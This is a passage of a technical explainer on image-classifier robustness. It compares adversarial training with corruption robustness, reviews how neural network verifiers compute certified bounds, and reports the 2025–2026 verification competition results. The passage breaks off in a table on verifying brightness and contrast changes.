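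The way test images are stored can affect a network's measured robustness. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested a network trained on Gaussian noise at the highest severity of that same corruption. The network was 57% accurate when the noise was added in memory and 10% accurate on the published files, which look almost identical to a person. A network can evidently learn to handle one exact kind of noise and fail on a slightly processed version of it, so it may also fail on noise that has passed through a camera's processing.

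### Evidence that attacks and noise expose the same errors

Ford and colleagues made the main case for the proxy. They used the linear-classifier formula from the previous section to calculate distance from error rate. If 1% of noise draws at $\sigma = 0.1$ cause an error, the boundary is only 0.23 away, although the noise has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image.

To see whether neural networks behave the same way, they measured two quantities for each test image: the noise strength at which 1% of draws cause an error, and the distance to the nearest error that an attack algorithm could find. They did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with noisy training images, and for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with counterexamples somewhat further away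 than its noise errors would suggest. (An attack can miss the nearest counterexample, so the true distances may be shorter.)

A theorem supports part of the argument without any assumption about the classifier. Suppose the error rate under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\mu$, with $\mu$ below one half. Then the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most

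$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian function $\Phi$ used earlier. At $\sigma = 0.1$, an error rate of 1% limits this distance to 0.23. For a median distance of 0.5, the error rate would have to be below about 3 in 10 million. So a network that is robust around most noisy images must almost never err on noisy images. Certificates usually concern the ball around a clean image, though, and the theorem doesn't extend to those. Nor does it apply to blur or fog.

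Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also raised accuracy on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, from 59.3% to 82.8% for shot noise and from 51.1% to 80.2% for glass blur. They also examined several published defences that had disabled the usual attack algorithms without making the networks more robust, and none of these improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Testing accuracy under noise takes little compute, so it is a useful check on a claim of norm-ball robustness.

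Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, add a qualification based on an artificial image task where they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors lay near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Attacks found errors almost everywhere, often on easy images. Training with Gaussian noise removed most of the errors found by attacks, a reduction similar to the 90% they saw when they restricted attacks to realistic images. The results therefore supported the link between attacks and noise, but neither was closely related to the errors on a clean test set.

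A clear exception occurs on MNIST, where Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was less accurate under noise than an ordinary one. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9%. Under "pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black, it was 27.5%, against 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes, but a change large enough to cross the threshold flips the pixel from one to the other. The linear picture then fails, because rounding gives robustness only inside the ball. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so rounding barely reduces accuracy on clean images. Verification papers often use MNIST, and high certified accuracy on it is therefore weak evidence of robustness to noise.

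### Gains on fine detail, losses on fog and contrast

The same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that did so well on noise lost accuracy on some other corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that, at the highest severity, its accuracy was 55.3% on low-contrast images, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network, and 44.2% on fog, compared with 76.6%. Training on Gaussian noise reduced accuracy on severe low contrast even further, to 19.4%. The harm therefore extends beyond norm-ball training and seems to come from teaching a network, by any method, to disregard noise-like changes.

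Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry its broad shading, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and carry fine detail. Natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies. Independent noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of its strength at high frequencies than a natural image does. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

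The basic experiment added a single wave of fixed Euclidean length, 4 on CIFAR-10, to 1,000 test images, and repeated this at every frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. In a second test, with random noise of length 8 restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network.

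They then forced a network to rely on low frequencies by placing a filter in front of it that removes fine detail. This involved no norm ball or random noise, but the pattern was similar. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 57% to 88%, and accuracy on fog fell from 90% to 82%. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the very lowest frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65%. These results are good evidence that reliance on particular frequencies causes at least some of the trade-off, since the filters change little else.

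Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness to corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, which should have helped with fog if frequency were all that mattered. Instead, accuracy on the densest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can do without fine detail but not broad shading, because broad shading carries most of the information in natural images. A change of brightness is close to a uniform shift, the lowest frequency of all, yet the adversarially trained network was 87% accurate on both clean and brightened images. It did worse than the ordinary network on brightened images only because it was less accurate on clean ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset,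 training method and architecture, so a frequency profile measured on one network may not apply to another.

The poor accuracy of adversarially trained networks on low-contrast images has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve frequencies. Reducing contrast pulls every pixel value towards the image's average, which shrinks the differences between images. If two images of different classes have the same average brightness and differ by at most 0.5 at any pixel, they differ by at most 0.05 at one-tenth of the contrast. The L-infinity balls of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) around the two faded images then overlap, so no classifier can label both correctly and be locally robust at both. Adversarial training aims for robustness only around the training images, but a network that has learned to ignore differences of this size will presumably ignore them in faded images too, where only such small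 differences separate the classes.

### How much depends on the radius

Early reports disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions at all. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the size of the ball. With ordinary training, their CIFAR-10 network was 74.6% accurate on CIFAR-10-C. With adversarial training in an L-infinity ball of radius 1/255 it reached 82.7%, but at 8/255, the radius most studies use, only 73.8%. They repeated the experiment with Euclidean balls and reported each corruption separately:

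| Corruption | Ordinary training | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
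| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Noise, glass blur and JPEG compression support the proxy view. Adversarial training improves accuracy on all three at every radius in the table, although these corruptions change an image by roughly ten times the smallest radius or more. Fog and contrast contradict the proxy view at every radius. Even at 0.01, the smallest radius Kireev and colleagues tried, accuracy on fog fell from 88.5% to 86.7%. Accuracy on motion blur and frost improves only when the radius is small. Each view is therefore right about some corruptions, but neither is right about average accuracy, which can go up or down with the radius.

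This matters for verification because a larger certified radius looks like a stronger result. Beyond a certain size, however, training for a larger ball lowers accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. The certifiable CIFAR-10 network from the verification competition, trained for a radius of 8/255, labels only 57% of clean images correctly. Kireev and colleagues' ordinary network, which has no protection against attacks, labels a higher percentage of corrupted images correctly.

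The benefit was also much smaller on larger images. On 224 by 224 pixel photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the best norm-ball training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to only 48.4%. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 55.2%, though the comparison favors this method because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, reached 59.3% when combined with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. For developers concerned about corruption rather than attacks, norm-ball training looks inefficient.

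Training on noise has its own problem, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. They trained one CIFAR-10 network entirely on images with noise of standard deviation 0.05. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, was lowest when the test noise was close to that strength and higher when there was less noise. Leaving half of the training images clean largely fixed this and raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training did not have the problem, because it trains against the worst case over the whole ball, which includes smaller changes.

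### Certified networks on corrupted images

These experiments used networks trained against attacks and measured their robustness by attacking them, without certificates. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested networks certified by randomized smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer and computes a Euclidean radius within which that answer cannot change, though there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. For each corruption and severity, they certified 500 images from CIFAR-10-C or 350 from ImageNet-C, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

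The ball in this study surrounds the *corrupted* image, so the question is whether a system that meets fog still has a guarantee against small further changes. Sun and colleagues report the average certified radius, counting a wrong answer as zero. These are the figures for the basic method, averaged over the five severities:

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
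| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.342 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.419 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.212 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.027 |

The guarantee nearly disappears on foggy ImageNet photographs. Two other, more elaborate training methods gave larger radii on clean CIFAR-10 images but showed the same weakness at low frequencies. Brightness is again an exception. Sun and colleagues class it as a low-frequency corruption, but it weakens the guarantee very little on CIFAR-10 and less than Gaussian noise does on ImageNet.

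Sun and colleagues argue that the corruptions themselves are not the cause, because networks built for corruption robustness, without certificates, stay accurate on the low-frequency group. The comparison is not quite fair because it sets accuracy against certified radius, which can shrink while the prediction stays correct. The experiment also can't separate the effect of certification from that of training, since smoothing requires a network trained on Gaussian noise, and this training harms performance on fog and contrast even without certification. Sun and colleagues did not test networks that a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can certify, which are trained differently.

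Better training recovers part of the loss. Sun and colleagues' method, FourierMix, alters training images at all frequencies and penalises inconsistent predictions. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average certified radius from 0.187 to 0.275 in fog and from 0.461 to 0.535 on clean images. On ImageNet-C it raised the average over all corruptions from 0.256 to 0.399, but a consistency penalty without these alterations achieved 0.395, so most of the improvement there evidently came from the penalty.

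How far such gains extend to new corruptions depends on what the training images looked like. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that the similarity between training alterations and test corruptions strongly predicts performance. Recent training methods did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in certified robustness on CIFAR-10. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image alterations that overlaps with the standard corruptions, raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372, but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on the dissimilar corruptions from Mintun and colleagues.

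## How verifiers compute a guarantee and what limits them

Randomized smoothing bases its certificates on a sample of noisy images. A deterministic verifier such as α,β-CROWN instead uses the network's arithmetic to calculate a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. A positive bound proves that the classifier is robust on that set, but the classifier may still be robust if the bound is negative. Verifiers differ mainly in how tight their bounds are and how long they take.

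Most layers of a network compute weighted sums of their inputs and then apply the ReLU function,

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Weighted sums are easy to bound. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because each can be on or off depending on the image. The two-pixel classifier needs two of them:

$$m(x_1, x_2) = 0.2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

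If each pixel may move by up to 0.08 from 0.5, the pixels can differ by at most 0.16, so the true lowest margin is 0.04. The classifier is therefore robust to these changes, but some verification methods cannot prove it.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, working forward layer by layer. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation.

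In the example, both differences range from −0.16 to 0.16, so each ReLU's output ranges from 0 to 0.16. Subtracting both upper limits gives a margin of 0.2 − 0.16 − 0.16 = −0.12. No image has that margin, since each pixel would have to be 0.16 brighter than the other. The separate limits don't record that the two ReLUs are never on together. Interval propagation can therefore prove this classifier robust only for radii below 0.05, half the true limit of 0.1.

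The error compounds with depth. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the layer preserves Euclidean distances, as a rotation does. Interval propagation makes every range ten times wider at each layer. After five such layers with no ReLUs between them, the computed ranges are 100,000 times as wide as at the start. But the five layers combined also preserve distances, so the true ranges can be at most ten times as wide as at the start.

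### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants, which preserves some of the connection between neurons. If the input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the relaxation allows every point in the triangle between the line and the graph. With limits of −0.16 and 0.16, the upper line is $0.5z + 0.08$. Adding the upper lines of the two ReLUs gives

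$$0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.08 + 0.5(x_2 - x_1) + 0.08 = 0.16$$

The pixel values cancel, and the margin is at least 0.04, which is exactly right.

This precision is partly luck. Write $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the changes to the two pixels and consider another classifier with margin

$$m'(\delta_1, \delta_2) = 0.2 - \text{ReLU}(\delta_1 + \delta_2) - \text{ReLU}(\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

Its lowest margin at radius 0.08 is also 0.04, and intervals again give −0.12. The upper lines add up to $\delta_1 + 0.16$, which can reach 0.24, so the linear relaxation gives −0.04, which is tighter than the interval bound but still not a proof.

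A verifier often bounds each ReLU with one upper and one lower line, then substitutes these lines backwards from the margin to the pixels. This gives a weighted sum of pixel values, and the verifier can compute its minimum over a norm ball in one step. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, according to the tool descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

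### Exact encodings

An exact method describes each ReLU without any slack. In mixed-integer programming, the verifier gives each ReLU a variable $a$ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and requires the output $y$ to satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - a)$$

These conditions force $y = z$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $a = 0$. A general-purpose solver then looks for the lowest margin. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe the triangle again, so the exact and relaxed problems differ only in whether each $a$ must be 0 or 1.

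A second exact approach, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), combines logical choices with arithmetic. The solver sets some ReLUs to on and others to off, then checks whether any image is consistent with those settings. If none is, it records which settings conflict and skips every other combination that contains the same conflict. NeuralSAT combines this kind of search with over-approximations of the network.

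A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative needs no choice, so the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs are uncertain. Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in that number. Relusplitter, a set of competition problems, includes networks rewritten to have more uncertain ReLUs but give the same outputs. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the problems and PyRAT, another verifier, solved 35%.

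### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bounds that are quick to compute with exact case splits. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier splits the problem into parts, for instance by treating one ReLU as on in one part and off in the other, and bounds each part. It sets aside every part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest until none remain, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

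Splitting on which pixel is brighter is enough to prove the original two-pixel classifier robust. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU outputs zero and the first at most 0.16, so even interval propagation gives a bound of 0.04. The same bound holds by symmetry when $x_2 \ge x_1$.

The second classifier needs two splits. The linear relaxation gives 0.04 when the first ReLU is off but still gives −0.04 when it is on, so the verifier must also split that case on the second ReLU. Both resulting parts give 0.04.

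| Method | Original classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True lowest margin | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Interval propagation | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Branch and bound | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The number of parts can double with every uncertain ReLU. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 ReLUs each, so there could be $2^{300}$ parts, or about $10^{90}$. α,β-CROWN nevertheless solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2025 competition, each within two minutes, because a good bound can prove the property for a huge number of parts at once. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

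### What the theory rules out

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. As with every NP-complete problem, no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. Solving a puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". If true is 1 and false is 0, then $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is zero exactly when that clause holds. A second group of ReLUs rules out fractional inputs, since $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

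The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so a verifier can still be fast on a particular network and image. The 2025 competition included 100 of these puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all of them, and PyRAT solved 59. The theorem also applies only to exact answers, so an incomplete verifier can be fast on every network if it leaves some cases undecided.

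Relaxations have a different limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many published verifiers solve versions of the same problem, in which each ReLU has its own convex region, such as the triangle. No verifier of this kind can do better than that problem's exact solution. They computed the exact solution for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it closed little of the gap between what existing verifiers could prove and what attacks could break.

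In the second two-pixel classifier, −0.04 is that exact solution, so no other choice of lines for the separate ReLUs would raise the bound. However, the outputs of the two ReLUs never add up to more than $\delta_1 + 0.08$, and adding this joint condition raises the bound to 0.04. Methods that treat several ReLUs together can therefore pass the barrier, and so can splitting. α,β-CROWN does both, adding extra conditions called cutting planes to tighten the bounds between splits.

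Interval propagation has a stricter limit. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a consistent robustness requirement on those points that intervals can't prove. Their earlier paper, *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), proved that for any continuous function, there is a network that approximates it with interval bounds as tight as desired. The two results are compatible because the later theorem fixes the network and then finds a requirement that intervals can't prove for it, while the earlier one fixes the function and the precision and then builds a network to suit them. Intervals can therefore work well on a network made for them, and developers now use them this way in training.

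### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition had 2,699 problems across 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of them (95%), NeuralSAT solved 90%, and PyRAT solved 78%. The overall share is high in large part because 1,080 of the problems came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. All 124 problems that α,β-CROWN did not solve came from image classification.

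The table shows its results on five regular benchmarks and three from an extended set (the vision transformers, VGG-16 and Relusplitter). "Inputs" are the numbers that the perturbation set can alter.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN, generated road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Relusplitter, rewritten networks | 13,000–625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | 171 of 220 |
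| CORA, digits and small photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |

These shares are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the proposers removed images that a basic method could already verify, to make the benchmarks harder. They also removed most of the transformer images for which an attack found a counterexample.

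The verifiers sometimes contradicted each other, and the scoring rule determined which results were accepted. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition under two rules. The strict rule counted a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers replayed it. The tolerant rule allowed a discrepancy of one millionth, because rounding can differ between machines. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and came first on that benchmark under the strict rule. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. α,β-CROWN had reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200 problems, so if these are genuine, at most 171 proofs could be correct. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

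SoundnessBench tests for such errors with 50 problems that all contain a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 false proofs, and CORA reported 18 false proofs and found no counterexamples. Under the strict rule, even these false proofs earned points. Under the tolerant rule, NeuralSAT had 17 wrong results across all regular benchmarks, CORA had 20, NNV had 19, PyRAT had 2 and α,β-CROWN had none. SobolBox had 437, but its developer describes its "robust" verdicts as unsound because they rely on sampling.

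At the July 2026 competition in Lisbon, α,β-CROWN won for the sixth year in a row. Ladner and colleagues counted more solved problems for it than in 2025, but the total depends on which problems the organisers include, so the increase is not evidence of progress. Kaulen and colleagues had suggested using a fixed set of benchmarks to compare results from year to year.

### Why free parameters can matter more than size

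Network size largely determines how long a verifier takes to compute one bound, and the number of free parameters in the perturbation set affects how many bounds it must compute.

A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller boxes, which a verifier can bound in moments, but doing the same for all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image produces $2^{3072}$ boxes, or about $10^{925}$.

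Counting ReLU patterns leads to the same conclusion. If an image changes linearly with a single parameter, such as a shift in brightness before any clipping, the altered images lie on a line. In a first layer of 1,000 ReLUs, each ReLU switches at most once along that line, so at most 1,001 on/off patterns can occur. With two parameters, the limit is 500,501. With 1,000 or more independent parameters, all $2^{1000}$ patterns are possible. Later layers can add many more patterns, but they start from far fewer if the image has only one or two parameters.

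The competition results fit this explanation. The cGAN networks generate a road image from five numbers and then estimate the distance to the vehicle in it. The largest has about 900 times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-10 vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved every cGAN problem and only 62.5% of the transformer problems. Some cGAN networks are also vision transformers, so network type probably doesn't fully explain the difference. VGG-16 is larger still, but some of its problems alter only one pixel.

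This comparison is suggestive at best, since the benchmarks also differ in how their developers trained the networks and selected the problems. Problems with few inputs can still be hard. Cersyve, a set of safety checks for control systems, has networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, but NeuralSAT solved only 10 of its 12 problems and PyRAT solved 8. Those checks must hold over the entire range of possible states, not just near one point, so the width of the input ranges matters as well as the number of inputs.

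This pattern is encouraging for realistic error models. A change of brightness or camera position may alter every pixel by far more than 2/255, but it has only one or a few parameters. A verifier benefits from this only if it preserves the connection between those parameters and the pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark covers small camera movements along or around one axis, but it loses that connection by giving each of the 5,376 pixel values its own independent range. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems, but these involved movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

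### Current certified accuracy

Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, which includes a verifier's bound in the quantity that training minimises. Interval bounds are the loosest, but they have worked best here because tighter relaxations make training harder to optimise. Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so recent methods combine them with attacks. CC-IBP, for example, uses a weighted average of the margin under attack and the interval bound. For the two-pixel classifier at radius 0.08, these are 0.04 and −0.12. With equal weights the average is −0.04, and training would adjust the network to raise it.

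De Palma improved on CC-IBP by also training the network to imitate the internal features of a "teacher" network that had undergone adversarial training. The resulting accuracies are averages over six training runs, with up to 600 seconds of verification per image:

| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% |
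| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% |

According to De Palma, another kind of network does better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its layers limit how fast any score can change as the image changes. If a change of size $\epsilon$ can move each score by at most $\epsilon$, the margin can fall by at most $2\epsilon$, so a margin above $2\epsilon$ proves that no such change can alter the prediction.

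The ImageNet result uses images with about a twelfth as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224, and the classifier still mislabels more than 70% of clean images. The ImageNet certificates in Sun and colleagues' study come from randomized smoothing and use Euclidean radii, so they are not comparable with this result.

### Why a timeout is not evidence

The teacher networks show that a network can resist attacks on many images that a verifier cannot certify. De Palma attacked the CIFAR-10 teacher for radius 2/255 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack algorithms, and 73.26% of test images kept their correct label. On the first 500 images, the verifier could certify only 1.2%. The student network was almost as resistant to attack, at 70.71%, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images, about fifty times as many.

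For roughly 72% of images, the teacher therefore has neither a known counterexample nor a proof of robustness. The attacks may have missed counterexamples, as NeuralSAT missed 20 of the 50 planted in SoundnessBench. It is just as possible that the teacher is robust on most of these images but has too many uncertain ReLUs for the verifier to prove it.

Whether a case times out can also depend on the tool and the time limit. In one ACAS Xu problem, nnenum found a counterexample in 1.2 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 6.6. NeuralSAT needed 114 seconds, just inside the limit of 116, and PyRAT found no answer. With a limit of 100 seconds, NeuralSAT would have left the problem undecided even though a counterexample exists. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a comparison that draws partly on the 2022 competition, found that the leading verifiers complement each other. For example, nnenum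 solved many problems that another tool, PeregriNN, could not, and vice versa. It is therefore worth running a second verifier on the images that the first leaves undecided.

A verifier finishes sooner when the true lowest margin is large, because a loose bound is then enough, or when a counterexample is easy to find. The undecided images are therefore mostly those whose lowest margin is close to zero, and we can't assume that they are robust as often as the decided ones.

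### Variation between training runs

Certified accuracy also varies between training runs. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks with different random seeds. At radius 0.007, the networks' certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the largest they found. At radii 0.006 and 0.008, the averages were 81.6% and 22.3%, with standard deviations of 22.3 and 20.5 points.

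These averages suggest a less alarming explanation for the spread between seeds. Increasing the radius by 0.002, half a brightness level, lowers the average certified share by 59 points, so a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius that seeds tolerate is enough to produce most of the spread. A developer could avoid part of this problem by reporting the largest certified radius for each image instead of the share certified at one radius.

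Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost. The spread was smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.198 points for accuracy and 4.9 to 11.8 points for the certified share at radii between 0.0003 and 0.0009.

Le and Cao also tested whether a network whose seed gives it a high certified share keeps that advantage on new images. They split the 100 test images into two halves and compared the networks' certified shares on each. Across the ten networks, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST and as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. They conclude that choosing the best seed may not help on unseen data. But with only 50 images in each half, chance alone can move a certified share by up to about 7 points, as much as changing the seed did at most of the radii, so the weak correlation may simply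 reflect the small test set.

They claim more broadly that random variation could explain many published improvements. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness they surveyed reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. However, the ten MNIST networks had ordinary training, while papers in this field usually test networks trained to be certifiable, which seem to vary much less. Over De Palma's six CIFAR-10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for average certified accuracy was ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 points at 8/255. The 0.92-point gain from using a teacher at 2/255 is larger than this variation, but the gain at 8/255 is only 0.16 points, which is within it.

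## Verifying changes of brightness and contrast

A change of brightness or contrast has a single parameter, so a verifier can treat that parameter as the input and the image as fixed. The user adds a layer in front of the network, called a prepended layer, that turns the parameter into an altered image. The verifier analyses this layer and the network together.

### One number instead of thousands

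Let $x_i$ be the pixel values of the original image, on the scale from 0 to 1. A brightness change adds the same amount $b$ to all of them:

$$x'_i = x_i + b, \qquad |b| \le \beta$$

A contrast change stretches or shrinks each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level $\mu$:

$$x'_i = \mu + c\,(x_i - \mu), \qquad |c - 1| \le \gamma$$

At $c = 0.5$ every pixel moves halfway towards $\mu$, and at $c = 0$ the picture is uniform grey.

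For a given image, both formulas are linear in the one unknown, so each fits in an ordinary network layer. Suppose a neuron in the first layer of the original network computes $\sum_i w_i x'_i + d$. Under a brightness change, this becomes

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\, b + \Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + d\Big)$$

The second bracket is the neuron's value for the unaltered image, and the first is the sum of its weights. Under a contrast change, it becomes

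$$c \sum_i w_i (x_i - \mu) + \Big(\mu \sum_i w_i + d\Big)$$

In either case, the verifier has one free variable, compared with 3,072 for a norm ball around a CIFAR-10 image. The rest of the network is unchanged, so existing verifiers can check it.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, used such layers for brightness, contrast, shifts and zooming, and solved the resulting problems with mixed-integer programming. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, extended the idea to hue, saturation and lightness, and wrote the formulas for these using ReLUs.

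When only one parameter varies, a verifier can avoid over-approximation. The altered images lie on a straight line, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm that cuts such a line into pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. On each piece, the difference between any two scores is linear in $b$ or $c$, so the lowest margin is at one end of the piece. Running the network on the end points of all the pieces therefore shows whether any altered image is misclassified, provided there aren't too many pieces to check.

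### Keeping the pixels linked

In the two-pixel classifier, the two ReLUs receive $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. The weights in each sum to zero, so the brightness shift $b$ cancels. For shifts of up to 0.4, the verifier then computes the true margin of 0.2, instead of the −0.6 obtained by giving each pixel a separate range.

Adding the layer is not enough with interval propagation, which turns the range of $b$ back into separate pixel ranges and gives a margin of −1.4. To prevent this, the user can multiply the prepended layer and the network's first layer into one, as in the formulas above. A verifier that substitutes its linear bounds backwards to $b$ keeps the pixels linked through $b$ without this step.

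Contrast works the same way. Take pixels of 0.55 and 0.45, with $\mu = 0.25$ and $c$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The pixels differ by $0.1c$, which is at most 0.15, so the margin never drops below 0.05. If the pixels are treated as separate ranges, 0.40 to 0.70 for the first and 0.35 to 0.55 for the second, their difference can reach 0.35 and the margin can fall to −0.15.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured the loss on real networks. The table gives the largest change they could certify for one CIFAR-10 network, averaged over 200 test images, and the smallest change at which a grid search found an error:

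| Change | Pixels independent | Pixels linked | Linked, range split into parts | Smallest error found |
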